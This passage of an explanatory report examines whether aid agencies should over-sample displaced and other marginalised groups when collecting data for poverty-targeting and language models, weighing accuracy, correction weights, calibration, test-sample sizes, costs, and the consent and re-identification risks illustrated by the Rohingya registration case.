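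In the digit experiment, the task was to tell odd numbers from even ones, so colour was irrelevant. Fine-tuning only on red digits reduced accuracy on green ones only slightly. Fine-tuning only on digits above five severely reduced accuracy on those below five, because digits such as 2 and 8 look very different. The distance between the low and high digits in the network's lists was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the distance between the colours.

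The team also proved a limit for one simple case. If the distance between two groups is at most ε for each correct answer, and developers retrain only the last stage of the network, then two models trained on different mixtures obey

difference in accuracy for a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

When ε is 0.02, changing the mixture can change a group's accuracy by at most four points beyond any change in overall accuracy. When ε is 0.17, the limit is 34 points, which is too loose to be useful, so support for the hypothesis in groups that far apart comes from experiments. Across datasets and models, groups that were further apart did tend to respond more to their share of the data, although the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the team retrained whole networks. Those networks were also more sensitive to the mixture, with slopes up to ten times as steep, so an agency that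 lightly fine-tunes somebody else's model should expect smaller effects from its choice of sample.

In two large models for reading X-rays, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy for those groups by two or three points. This supports choosing a sample by its effect, and it suggests that the groups that affect a model's accuracy may differ from those that matter to an aid agency. That difference could also explain the result in Togo. It would matter little which region the interviews come from if calls and mobile payments signal poverty in much the same way in every region, though nobody has yet measured whether they do.

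Measuring how much displaced people differ from others would be difficult. The comparison has to separate poor households from the rest, and a proportional sample of 2,000 contains only about 20 displaced households that are not poor. Small samples also tend to exaggerate differences between groups, so the measure could lead an agency to over-sample unnecessarily.

Alloula and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, that organisations could misuse their findings to justify not paying for data about marginalised groups. A finding that one broad division makes no difference is also weak evidence about narrower groups within it. A model might perform about as well for displaced people in towns as for their neighbours and still fail for those in camps. An agency that wants to skip collecting training interviews from a group still needs test interviews with that group to check that skipping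 them is safe.

### When more interviews cannot help

Suppose interviewers in the example country overvalue food rations and so record a quarter of poor displaced households as not poor. The survey would then estimate the group's poverty rate at about 60% instead of 80%. Increasing the sample from 100 to 308 would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be centred on 60%. A model trained on these labels would learn to exclude the same families, and a test using similar labels would count those exclusions as correct. Correcting the original 100 labels would help displaced people more than collecting another 208 with the same errors.

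Labels can also be worse for one group because of a deliberate choice. The Demographic and Health Surveys shift the locations they publish, by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside according to *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025). A developer may therefore pair a village's wealth score with a satellite image of somewhere else. Adding rural clusters brings in more of these mismatches. The test data contain them too, so the model looks worse in rural areas than it is. Using exact locations under strict controls, or wider images, would address the problem more directly.

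Sometimes the labels are sound but the model lacks the information to predict them. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) compares predictions in nine African countries. The best model accounted for about half the variation between households in Burkina Faso but only about 14% in Ethiopia. Ethiopia had more than twice as many cases as Uganda, where the figure was 41%, so sample size cannot fully explain the difference. Switching between a simple linear model and a more flexible one changed little in either country. If the questions asked in Ethiopia reveal little about consumption, the agency needs to improve them before it collects more responses.

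Some outcomes are also harder to predict because they vary more. A farming family may eat well after the harvest and badly before it, while its phone records and the satellite image of its village stay almost the same. More interviews would not remove this error, because the model's data would still not show when each family was surveyed. An agency that kept sampling the group with the highest error rate could spend its whole budget on such families without reducing the error.

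Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found signs of such limits in all ten countries they studied. National maps ranked places by wealth fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.83 (1 is a perfect ranking). The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 within the countryside alone and from 0.51 to 0.74 within towns. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from villages, since satellite images show buildings and roads clearly and towns are usually richer. A poor neighbourhood in a large city can look prosperous in these images.

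This skewed aid in simulated programmes that paid the poorest 20% of places. In eight countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid when it was allocated using the maps than they would have with accurate wealth data. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth follows the urban-rural divide less closely, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much and some of the urban poor were missed. Adding rural interviews would be the wrong response in those two countries.

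Aiken and colleagues trace part of the problem to a general habit of predictive models. When the evidence is unclear, a model keeps its average error down by guessing close to the middle of its training data. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, found the same pattern in African wealth maps, which rated poor places too rich and rich places too poor. They describe it as

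prediction = k × true wealth + m

where k is below 1. Take k as 0.7, with average wealth in the training data at 40 on a scale of 100, which makes m equal to 12. The model would then place a village with a true score of 20 at 26, and a town with a score of 60 at 54. If over-sampling poor places lowered the training average to 35, the predictions would fall to 24.5 and 52.5. The village would now qualify for a programme with a cut-off of 25. But every prediction has fallen by the same 1.5 points, so a programme that pays the poorest fifth of places would choose exactly the same ones.

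Developers can undo the pull without more interviews by estimating k and m on labelled data they have set aside and reversing the formula. This restores the village's score to 20 but again leaves the ranking unchanged. A correction changes who gets aid under a fixed quota only if it differs between groups. Aiken and colleagues tried such a correction, shifting rural and urban predictions separately until each group's average was right. The shares of aid often moved closer to the correct ones, but in the Philippines and the United States the correction could make them less accurate, because it always sent more aid to rural areas. It also required knowing which places were rural, and most of the benefit disappeared when the team had to guess that from the images.

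Extra interviews with displaced people would be modestly useful even if training on them didn't improve the model further, because the agency could use them to estimate a separate correction for that group. With 308 households instead of 100, it could estimate the group's average wealth, and so the size of the correction, about 1.75 times as precisely. To apply the correction, it would still need to know which people on its list are displaced.

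### Languages spoken in crises

Speech recognition has the detailed learning curves that poverty prediction lacks. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, fine-tuned a general speech model on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They counted the words it got wrong:

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
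|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 10.9% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.2% |
| 1,400 | 7.1% |

The first 50 hours of data greatly improved the model, but the last 900 improved it by only about one percentage point. Doubling the data from 50 to 100 hours cut errors by 13%, as the formula in the last section predicts when p is 0.2. The first hour made the model slightly worse, and a slow start like this can mislead a greedy algorithm.

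These figures support sampling languages almost equally when several start with no data. With 200 hours to record, an agency could bring one language to an error rate of 9.8% or, if errors fell at the same rate in each language, bring four to about 12.5%. However, *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports that the benefit of more data depends strongly on the language. For one model, the error rate in Afrikaans fell from 22.7% with one hour of data to 3.2% with 50, while languages with larger datasets improved slowly beyond 50 to 100 hours. The Kinyarwanda recordings were also unusually clean, with one speaker at a time and little background noise, unlike a call from a crowded camp.

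Faulty labels affect speech data as well. Akera and colleagues trained another model on 270 hours of Kikuyu, spoken in Kenya, and examined 2,187 test recordings on which it got at least 40% of the words wrong. In 38.6% of them, the transcript used to score the model seemed to be noisy or unclear. That figure is rough, because the team flagged problems automatically and counted very short transcripts with high error rates as suspect. Still, adding more training speech will not correct errors in the transcripts used for scoring.

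DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* that recording real speech costs at least $100 to $150 an hour. They had one AI system write sentences and another read them aloud, for less than 1% of that cost. In Hausa, which is widely spoken in northern Nigeria, training on 250 hours of real speech and 250 hours of synthetic speech worked as well as training on 500 hours of real speech. In Chichewa, adding twice as much synthetic speech as real speech cut errors by about 6.5%. In Dholuo, which is spoken around Lake Victoria, synthetic speech improved results on some test data but not on others.

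All the synthetic voices were male because the team had trained them on recordings of men reading the Bible. A planner who counted only hours per language would see a larger sample but miss that it contained no additional women's speech.

Translation has improved faster in coverage than in quality. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on health-related sentences in 36 languages. In 2020 more than half of the languages in their test collection had no commercial translation system, and now at least one product handles each of the 36. But some systems still produced almost useless translations from English into languages such as Dinka, spoken in South Sudan. Microsoft's translator and the Claude model they tested did not support Dinka, Kanuri or Nigerian Fulfulde at all. (Several of the chatbot models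 were small versions, so larger ones may do better.)

Most systems translated into English much better than out of it, which the team attributes to the vast amount of English in the systems' training data. An agency could therefore understand a message from a Dinka speaker but be unable to send a usable reply. The test compares finished products rather than different amounts of training data, so it shows where the gaps are but does not prove that more recordings or texts would close them.

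Even a small improvement can be worth paying for when a model directs large sums of money. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates the cost of cash transfers that would reduce the poverty rate to 1%, using models trained on national surveys. Training on all the available data instead of 90% of it cut that cost by 1%. If surveys 10% larger saved another 1%, they would save about $3 billion worldwide and cost tens of millions of dollars more to run.

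The estimate treats all survey data alike, but the same reasoning applies to a single group. In a country of two million households with the example's population shares, 80,000 displaced households are poor. If 208 extra interviews cut their exclusion error rate by one percentage point, 800 more of them would receive aid, almost four for every interview. But with a fixed budget, the extra interviews mean fewer interviews with other groups. If the exclusion error rate among the 480,000 poor settled households rose by about 0.17 percentage points as a result, that would cancel the gain.

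## What over-sampling costs in accuracy and statistical validity

On a fixed budget, each extra interview with a displaced household replaces one with another household, usually a settled one. National figures lose accuracy first because four in five households are settled. The agency can correct most of this error with weights. Harm to a trained model is harder to detect because over-sampling can distort its predicted probabilities while barely changing its accuracy.

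### The national poverty rate

Without correction weights, the equity-weighted sample puts the example country's poverty rate at 42.3% and equal sampling puts it at 53.3%, against a true 35.5%. Under equal sampling, the weights are 0.80 ÷ ⅓ = 2.4 for settled households, 0.45 for remote rural ones and 0.15 for displaced ones, and the weighted estimate is

(2.4 × 30% + 0.45 × 50% + 0.15 × 80%) / 3 = 35.5%

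The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey, deliberately over-sampled low-income households when it began in 1968. Its unweighted data put the 1967 poverty rate at 26%, but with weights the figure was 12%, close to the official 13% (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013, *What Are We Weighting For?*).

Weighting makes estimates less precise, because the result depends heavily on the people with large weights. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted interviews that would be as precise:

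effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the equity-weighted sample, this is about 4,000,000 / 2,308, or 1,733.

| | Representative sampling | Multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 35.5% | 42.3% | 53.3% |
| Weighted estimate | 35.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Effective sample size | 2,000 | 1,733 | 1,002 |
| Margin of error, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

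Leaving out the weights would therefore do far more harm than using them. Without them, the estimate from the equity-weighted sample would be almost seven points too high, whereas using them widens the margin of error by less than a fifth of a point. Equal sampling loses much more precision because it halves the effective sample size.

*Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* (Kalton, Brick and Lê), a chapter in a UN handbook, warns against applying Kish's formula uncritically, because it assumes that answers vary equally within every group. That is nearly true in the example, where a calculation from the actual poverty rates gives 1,740 and 1,014 instead of the formula's 1,733 and 1,002. If one group's answers varied much more than the others', over-sampling that group could make the national estimate more precise.

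Moderate over-sampling of one small group only slightly increases the variance of a national estimate. According to Kalton and colleagues' figures, sampling 5% of the population at four times the rate of everyone else increases the variance by 11%. At 20 times the rate, the increase is 86%. If the over-sampled group were half the population, a fourfold rate would increase the variance by 56%.

Other design choices can increase variance more than over-sampling does. *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand* reports that the unequal weights from sampling some strata more heavily add 12% to the survey's variance, while interviewing only one person per household adds 29%.

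### Probabilities and eligibility cut-offs

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual rates, so that about 60% of the households it rates as 60% likely to be poor are poor. Over-sampling a group can make the model less well calibrated when its inputs don't include group membership.

Suppose the phone records of 60% of poor households and 30% of other households show only very small top-ups, and that this is true in every group. A model that sees only the top-ups would give these probabilities of poverty:

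| Training sample | Small top-ups | Larger top-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 52% | 24% |
| Multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 | 59% | 30% |
| Equal | 70% | 40% |

Only the first row is right for the country as a whole. If the agency added up the second row's probabilities across two million households to plan its budget, it would expect about 124,000 more poor households than there are. If it paid every household with a probability above 55%, the equity-weighted model would pay everyone with small top-ups and the representative model would pay nobody. (The difference is so stark because the model has only one clue.)

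A model that also took group membership as an input would avoid the problem. Households with small top-ups would get probabilities of 46% if settled, 67% if remote rural and 89% if displaced, whichever of the three samples the developers used. But a phone company's subscriber list rarely records who is displaced.

The shift also does no harm if the agency has money for a fixed number of households and pays those with the highest probabilities. In the example, households with small top-ups rank first under all three samples.

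Medical researchers have studied a related practice, rebalancing data by outcome until cases and non-cases are equally common. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Rebalancing did not help the models rank patients by risk, and it made their predicted probabilities worse, raising the average squared gap between prediction and outcome by 0.029 to 0.080. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites a study of 1,566 models which also found that rebalancing led to overestimated risks and generally did not improve ranking. Sampling by group with multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 is much milder than making outcomes equally common, so it will probably do the same kind of damage but less of it.

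Rebalancing often reduces the number of missed cases, but as Andersen and colleagues note, developers can usually get the same reduction by lowering the cut-off on a well-calibrated model. If over-sampling raises everyone's predicted probability of poverty, exclusion errors fall because the programme pays more households, even if the model is no better at identifying poor ones. An agency could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model, so it should compare models at the same number of households paid.

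Cut-offs matter a great deal in existing programmes. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, which predict a household's consumption from its housing, education and possessions (*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, 2026). Across nine African countries, a basic version had an average exclusion error rate of about 72%, a figure that *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* takes from *A Poor Means Test?*, by Brown, Ravallion and Van de Walle. *A Poor Means Test?* also found that fitting the model to a lower point in the distribution of consumption, instead of the average, worked better in most cases, and this change needs no new interviews.

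The standard formula for undoing a shift in base rates multiplies the predicted odds of poverty by the true odds and divides by the odds in the training sample. In the top-ups example, it correctly turns 59% back into 52%. However, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) points out that the formula is exact only if resampling changes nothing except how common each outcome is. Over-sampling a group usually changes more than that. Displaced households are 11% of the country's poor households but 29% of the poor households in the equity-weighted sample, and they may use their phones differently from poor settled households. Recalibrating the model on separate data, with correction weights, is safer.

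An agency can also choose its cut-off directly from such data. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) describes a method for satellite poverty maps that uses labelled examples to keep the share of poor places it misses at a chosen target. The method then sorts places into those that get aid, those that do not and those that need a survey first.

Suppose an agency wanted to miss no more than 10% of poor displaced households. With only 16 of them in its data, the method would require a cut-off generous enough to include all 16. With 49, it could leave out four. A small sample therefore forces the agency to pay more households that aren't poor, because it can't tell how lenient the cut-off needs to be. If the agency pools displaced households with other groups to set a single cut-off, it needs correction weights, or it will meet its target for the sample's mix of poor households instead of the country's.

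### Correction weights during training

Developers can also apply correction weights during training, by multiplying each household's error by its weight. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for models meant to serve a whole population, because unweighted training favours over-sampled groups.

But the agency may have over-sampled those groups in order to favour them. In the earlier choice between two models, the equity-weighted sample led the developer to pick model B, which made fewer mistakes about displaced and remote rural households. Correction weights would return the groups' shares of the training error to 80%, 15% and 5%, and the developer would pick model A again. The 308 displaced households would still show the model a wider variety of displaced households, but together they would count for no more than 100 do in a representative sample.

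Training without weights has the opposite effect. It amounts to counting each error about a remote rural household twice and each error about a displaced household four times. An agency that chose those multipliers only to get precise estimates would have adopted priority weights without deciding on them. It can keep the two decisions apart by setting

training weight = correction weight × priority weight

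With priority weights of 1, 2 and 4, every household has a training weight of 1.3, which is the same as using no weights. If the agency counted errors about displaced households only twice as much as errors about settled ones, the training weight for displaced households would be 0.65.

Correction weights make little difference when the model has group membership as an input, is flexible enough to fit each group well, and is trained on data from people sampled at random within each group. Over-sampling then changes the amount of data on each group but not the patterns in that data, so the weights mostly add noise.

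Weights matter much more when the chance of selection depended on the outcome. The US income survey selected extra households because their incomes were low, and this distorted relationships between variables as well as averages. In the unweighted data, black men who headed households earned 71% as much as white men with the same schooling and potential work experience. With weights, the figure was 77%. Solon and colleagues think the likely reason is that the survey drew its extra households especially from the non-metropolitan South. An aid agency would run the same risk if it over-sampled villages because they had already reported hunger.

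Training with survey weights can make little difference in practice. Oh and colleagues trained one model with weights and one without to predict diabetes from a US health survey that over-samples older people and minorities. On unweighted test data, both scored 0.782 for ranking people with diabetes above people without it. On weighted test data, the model trained with weights scored 0.830 and the other 0.809, with overlapping margins of error. Weighting the test data changed the scores more consistently than weighting the training data did. Oh and colleagues suggest trying both training methods and using the simpler one if the results agree.

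### Weighting by group and outcome together

Some developers use "reweighting" to mean something quite different. In a popular method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, each person's weight depends on both group and outcome:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

The weights make the outcome equally common in every group. In the example country, a poor displaced household would get a weight of 0.355/0.80, or 0.44, and a displaced household that is not poor would get 0.645/0.20, or 3.2. A model trained on the weighted data would learn that 35.5% of displaced households are poor, the same as everyone else. Interviewing more displaced households, chosen at random, would instead leave their poverty rate in the sample at 80%.

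*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people each. In the most relevant scenario, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. With reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

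Accuracy barely changed because a drop in false positives nearly offset a rise in missed cases. For every 10,000 members of the minority, the reweighted model flagged 82 fewer people who had the condition and about 72 fewer who did not, a total of 154. In an aid programme, that would mean more exclusion errors and fewer inclusion errors.

The gap between the two groups' miss rates, a common fairness measure, would have shown an improvement. It shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of that change came from a rise in the minority's miss rate. The minority's miss rate rose with all six types of model the team tried, by 3.9 to 6.2 points. When the higher-prevalence group was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2 points. The method pulls every group towards the overall rate, which is closer to the large group's own rate, so the small group moves further.

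Ionescu and colleagues assumed that the labels were correct. The result can reverse if a group's cases are under-recorded, for example because its members are less likely to be screened. The group then looks healthier in the data than it is, and pulling it towards the average may correct the mistake. In the simulations where the minority had the lower recorded rate, its miss rate fell by 11.2 points.

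The method helps only when under-recording is severe. In the earlier example, interviewers overlooked a quarter of poor displaced households, so the group's recorded poverty rate was 60% instead of 80%. Since 60% is still well above the national rate, the method would lower the group's predictions further and worsen the exclusion errors.

The simulated models had group membership as an input, and nothing else in the data distinguished the groups. Without that input, a model would have to learn group differences from related information, such as location, and the effects could be different. The study is a good reason to avoid this method when one group really is poorer, but it is not evidence against drawing a larger random sample of displaced people.

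### Test samples

Even a group that needs few training interviews needs enough test interviews to check the model's errors. *AllotNet* (2026) tests a method for ranking households for aid. In its Libyan data, only ten households met one definition of need, and the method missed six of them. With so few households, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and *AllotNet* calls the Libyan errors noise.

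An agency can calculate how many test interviews it needs from the precision it wants. If it expects to miss about a quarter of poor households and wants a margin of error of ten percentage points, it needs about 72 poor households from each group. That takes 240 interviews with settled households, 144 with remote rural ones and 90 with displaced ones. The displaced group requires the fewest interviews because most displaced households are poor, but 90 is still far more than the 20 in a proportional test sample of 400.

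The order is reversed for inclusion errors. The agency would need 72 displaced households that are not poor, which would take 360 interviews, to estimate with similar precision how often the model selects them. It should decide which error matters most before it chooses the test sample.

Suppose the test gave these results:

| Group | Test interviews | Poor households missed | Margin of error, in points | Share of all poor households |
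|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 240 | 20% | 9 | 68% |
| Remote rural | 144 | 30% | 11 | 21% |
| Displaced | 90 | 40% | 11 | 11% |
| Whole population | 474 | 24% | 7 | 100% |

The agency should publish all four rows. The national figure alone would not show the 40%, and the group figures alone would not show how many poor people the programme misses overall. To combine exclusion error rates, the agency must weight each group by its share of poor households. Weighting by population share would give 22.5%, which is too low, and the plain average of the three rates is 30%.

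Test data must also be separate from training data. Surveys sample neighbouring households together in clusters, so a model can do well on a household partly because it was trained on the neighbours. In *svylearn*, Adetunji and Adetunji (2026) present software that keeps each cluster entirely in either the training data or the test data. They cite their earlier study of heart, kidney and metabolic disease, in which 95% intervals from ordinary testing contained the true value only 30.2% of the time, compared with 95.0% for intervals that accounted for the survey design and weights.

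Keeping clusters whole makes small groups harder to test. At 24 households per cluster, the 90 displaced households would come from about four camps or neighbourhoods. Ten clusters of nine households would represent displaced people better but cost more to visit.

By default, Adetunji and Adetunji's software also requires at least five people with the outcome and five without it to fit a full calibration curve. Otherwise it only shifts the average prediction. Of the 20 displaced households in a proportional test sample, about four would not be poor, just short of the minimum for a separate curve for displaced people. In any case, the agency would need different households for recalibration and the final test, because reusing the same ones would make the model look better than it is.

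### The price of an interview

So far we have assumed that every interview costs the same. Suppose instead that an interview costs $20 in a settled community, $40 in a remote rural area and $60 in a camp where staff need security clearance and transport.

| | Representative sampling | Multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 2,000 interviews | $50,000 | $61,500 | $80,000 |
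| Interviews for $50,000 | 2,000 | 1,625 | 1,250 |
| Displaced households among them | 100 | 250 | 417 |
| Effective sample size for national estimates | 2,000 | 1,408 | 627 |

On a budget of $50,000, the equity-weighted plan now loses 30% of the effective sample instead of 13%. Kalton and colleagues note that when costs differ greatly between groups, the most efficient design for national estimates takes more people from the cheaper groups. At these prices, and if answers varied equally within each group, that design would sample displaced households at about 58% of the rate for settled ones. Efficiency and equity conflict here, and poor or insecure areas are often the expensive ones to sample.

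The agency could instead pay the extra $11,500 and do all 2,000 interviews, but that money would cover $50 payments to 230 households. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* observes that little research has compared spending on better proxy means tests with spending on transfers. The interviews could still be worth the money if they brought aid to 800 more poor displaced households, as in the earlier estimate, and errors about settled households barely rose.

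### Gains for the majority

Over-sampling one group need not make a model less accurate for everyone else. Inness (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrates the usual worry with maps of disaster damage. If most people live in houses on paved roads and a few live in metal-roofed huts, a model can make errors on the huts with little effect on its average error, and correcting those errors will often lower overall accuracy. In Rolf's experiments, however, average error changed little across a wide range of mixtures of training data, and some researchers have found that data about one group can improve results for another.

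*MIME* (Chari, Ba and colleagues, 2022) replaced part of a majority's training data with minority data while keeping the total fixed. It tested this on photographs of faces and pets, chest X-rays and census records. The majority's accuracy improved in 23 of 27 trials, by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points depending on the dataset. In one test of classifying faces as male or female, making dark-skinned people 10% of the data raised accuracy for light-skinned people by about 1.5 points.

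Their explanation is that a model learns most about where to draw the line between two answers from borderline cases, and that groups that are harder to classify have more of them. The benefit disappears if the groups are too different. When the team used humans as the minority group in the training data for a model that tells male chickens from female ones, accuracy on the chickens fell. In the other experiments, too much minority data also reduced accuracy on the majority.

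The gains are probably somewhat overstated. The team counted a trial as a success if any of several mixtures beat the training set with no minority data, and it recorded the best test score each model reached during training. Both choices make lucky results more likely. The team also defined the minority as the group that is harder to classify, which may not be the smaller or poorer one. A representative sample in the example country already draws 20% of its interviews from remote rural and displaced people, so the finding supports including small groups more strongly than it supports a multiplier of 4.

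## Risks and burdens for the people who are sampled more

An extra interview takes a household's time and creates a record that someone could later use against it. With multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, the example agency interviews 308 households instead of 100, or about three in a thousand of the country's 100,000 displaced households. That average understates the burden, because interviews cluster in a few places and displaced people are often less free to refuse.

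### Repeated interviews

The 308 interviews would take place in about 13 camps or neighbourhoods, at 24 households per cluster. In a neighbourhood with 100 displaced households, the team would visit about one in four. Other agencies may choose the same places. If ten surveys each drew a fresh random sample of 355 of the 4,500 households in WFP's Juba example, 56% of households would be interviewed at least once and 18% at least twice.

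Tired people may give worse answers. Someone who has learned that reporting a missed meal leads to ten more questions may say that nobody missed one. If a tenth of poor displaced households did this and the agency recorded them as not poor, the group's measured poverty rate would fall from 80% to 72%. As with other faulty labels, more interviews would not correct the error.

Other people stop taking part. Haas argues that communities may disengage if they see an agency's AI tools as biased or political, which leaves the agency with less data and worse systems. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh protested against a registration drive in late 2018, partly because they feared it would lead to forced returns to Myanmar. Refusals can bias a sample whether people refuse out of fear or fatigue. If an agency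 replaces people who refuse with more willing neighbours, it will reach its target of 308 interviews but still lack data on the people who trust it least.

An agency can spread the burden by skipping households that were recently interviewed, but it then has to keep a list of who took part, which is more personal data to protect.

### Consent when aid is at stake

People in crises often provide information because registration, assessments or services depend on it, as Vinck and Pham (2026) note in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*. They also cannot make a meaningful choice when nobody can foresee how companies or other agencies will use the data. Over-sampling by need therefore sends more requests to the people least able to refuse.

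*The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems* (Ragnet, 2024) reports that many South Sudanese refugees in Uganda's Bidi Bidi settlement felt compelled to give WFP their biometric data, such as fingerprints, to get food. Some went without food aid because the system had trouble reading the fingerprints of older people and manual labourers.

The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that 300 to 400 refugee families in Bangladesh lost food aid in 2025 after refusing to give fingerprints and iris scans. Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list* reports UNHCR's reply that it reserves food for refugees whose registration it has verified, and that it had counselled the families and found no grounds for treating them differently. UNHCR also said that health facilities remained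 open to them, but a refugee representative told The Diplomat that clinics had turned people away.

Both cases concern registration for aid, whereas a survey that collects training data is usually voluntary. But a household may not believe this if the interviewer works for the agency that hands out food. The agency can make refusal safer by hiring a separate organisation to do the interviews and by not telling the staff who distribute aid which households refused. It should also compare refusal rates between places. If 5% of households refuse in towns and none refuse in the camps, people in the camps probably don't feel free to say no.

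Dependence on aid can also make the sampling frame inaccurate. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that some Bangladeshi families living around the camps registered as Rohingya in the hope of relief. Of about 500 such families in two camp areas, at least 420 are in the refugee database. A team that over-sampled refugees from this database would interview some people who are not refugees.

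### Small groups and re-identification

Removing names does not make a record anonymous. Suppose that in a camp of 500 households, only one is headed by a deaf person from a particular ethnic minority. If the agency interviews 25 households there, that household has a 5% chance of being included. If over-sampling raises the number to 77, the chance rises to 15%. If the household is interviewed and the agency publishes a file that lists camp, ethnicity and disability, any neighbour could find its record and read about its income and illnesses.

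Sampling protects people because outsiders cannot be sure who took part, and that protection weakens as an agency interviews more of a group. If four households matched a record, a stranger would have only a one-in-four chance of guessing whose it was, but a neighbour who had seen the interviewer visit just one of them would know. *Microdata*, a chapter in Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), warns that collecting data on everyone in a stratum carries higher risks than sampling it. Risk also rises as groups get smaller, as de Wolf and Schulte Nordholt point out in *Statistical Disclosure Control and special focus groups*.

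Humanitarian survey files often carry a risk of identifying respondents. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Statistical Disclosure Control* (2019) describes checks on 59 datasets that organisations had uploaded to its platform. The Centre judged that this risk was too high to publish 38 of them. The contributors of 14 of those 38 agreed to let the Centre alter their data to reduce the risk, but only five of the 14 became public. The Centre was assessing risk, and it does not report that anyone came to harm.

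A community can suffer even if nobody links any record to a person. Suppose 40 households in the camp belong to one clan. The agency interviews six of them, and all six mention a relative in an armed group. An army officer who reads the file may suspect all 40 households, including the 34 the agency never interviewed. Over-sampling makes this worse, because six matching answers are more convincing than the two a representative sample would produce.

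Vinck and Pham warn that anonymised data can support harmful inferences of this kind about whole communities. The usual protection, statistical disclosure control, blurs or removes details so that outsiders cannot match records to people. The Centre for Humanitarian Data notes that these methods are not specifically designed to stop someone from using the data to guess more accurately about a person. A team could also train a model on the six answers and use it to flag members of the clan in other camps.

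### Recording ethnicity, legal status and disability

An agency can draw a proportional sample by picking households at random, without knowing which group each one belongs to. To over-sample displaced people, it usually needs to know beforehand which households are displaced. If it picked 308 displaced households from a list, the list would have to identify all 100,000 of them as displaced, even though the agency would never interview most of them.

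Interviewers could instead ask at the door whether a household is displaced and interview only those that are. If displaced households make up 5% of the population, interviewers would have to visit about 6,160 homes to find 308, and the question might frighten people without legal status. Sampling from known camps avoids both problems but misses displaced people who live elsewhere.

The Rohingya case shows how a list of refugees can put the people on it at risk. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape a military crackdown in Myanmar. In 2018 Bangladesh and UNHCR began registering them jointly and issuing the cards they needed to get aid. By early 2021, Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no role in drawing up the lists,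 but that those sent from 2019 on used data from the joint registration.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about how UNHCR had registered them. Twenty-three said staff told them to register for the aid card and did not mention that Myanmar might receive their data. The other said an officer asked for his consent, but he thought he would probably not get the card if he refused. UNHCR recorded each person's answer about sharing data with Myanmar on a receipt printed only in English, which three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one refugees later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would send them back.

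UNHCR denies wrongdoing. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), UNHCR says that staff asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's consent at least twice and explained that refusing would not affect aid. It describes the data as a way to establish where refugees used to live and so their right to return. UNHCR also told Human Rights Watch that it had found no harm from the sharing, though it acknowledged that fuller explanations might have helped in some cases.

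Twenty-four interviews cannot establish how many of the 830,000 people gave proper consent. UNHCR says that the vast majority agreed, but it did not tell Human Rights Watch how many refused, which would help show whether people felt free to refuse. UNHCR also acknowledged that it had not carried out a full data protection impact assessment, which its own policy requires before risky data transfers.

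Myanmar is still using the lists. By the end of July 2026, it had checked 426,545 of 828,824 names, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). It accepted 308,797 people as former residents, said it could not verify 113,507 and accused 4,241 of involvement in terrorism. Plans to return the refugees have so far failed, so the mass forced return that many feared has not happened. But the people on the lists cannot take their data back. Rahman, in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data are virtually impossible to get rid of once an agency has shared them.

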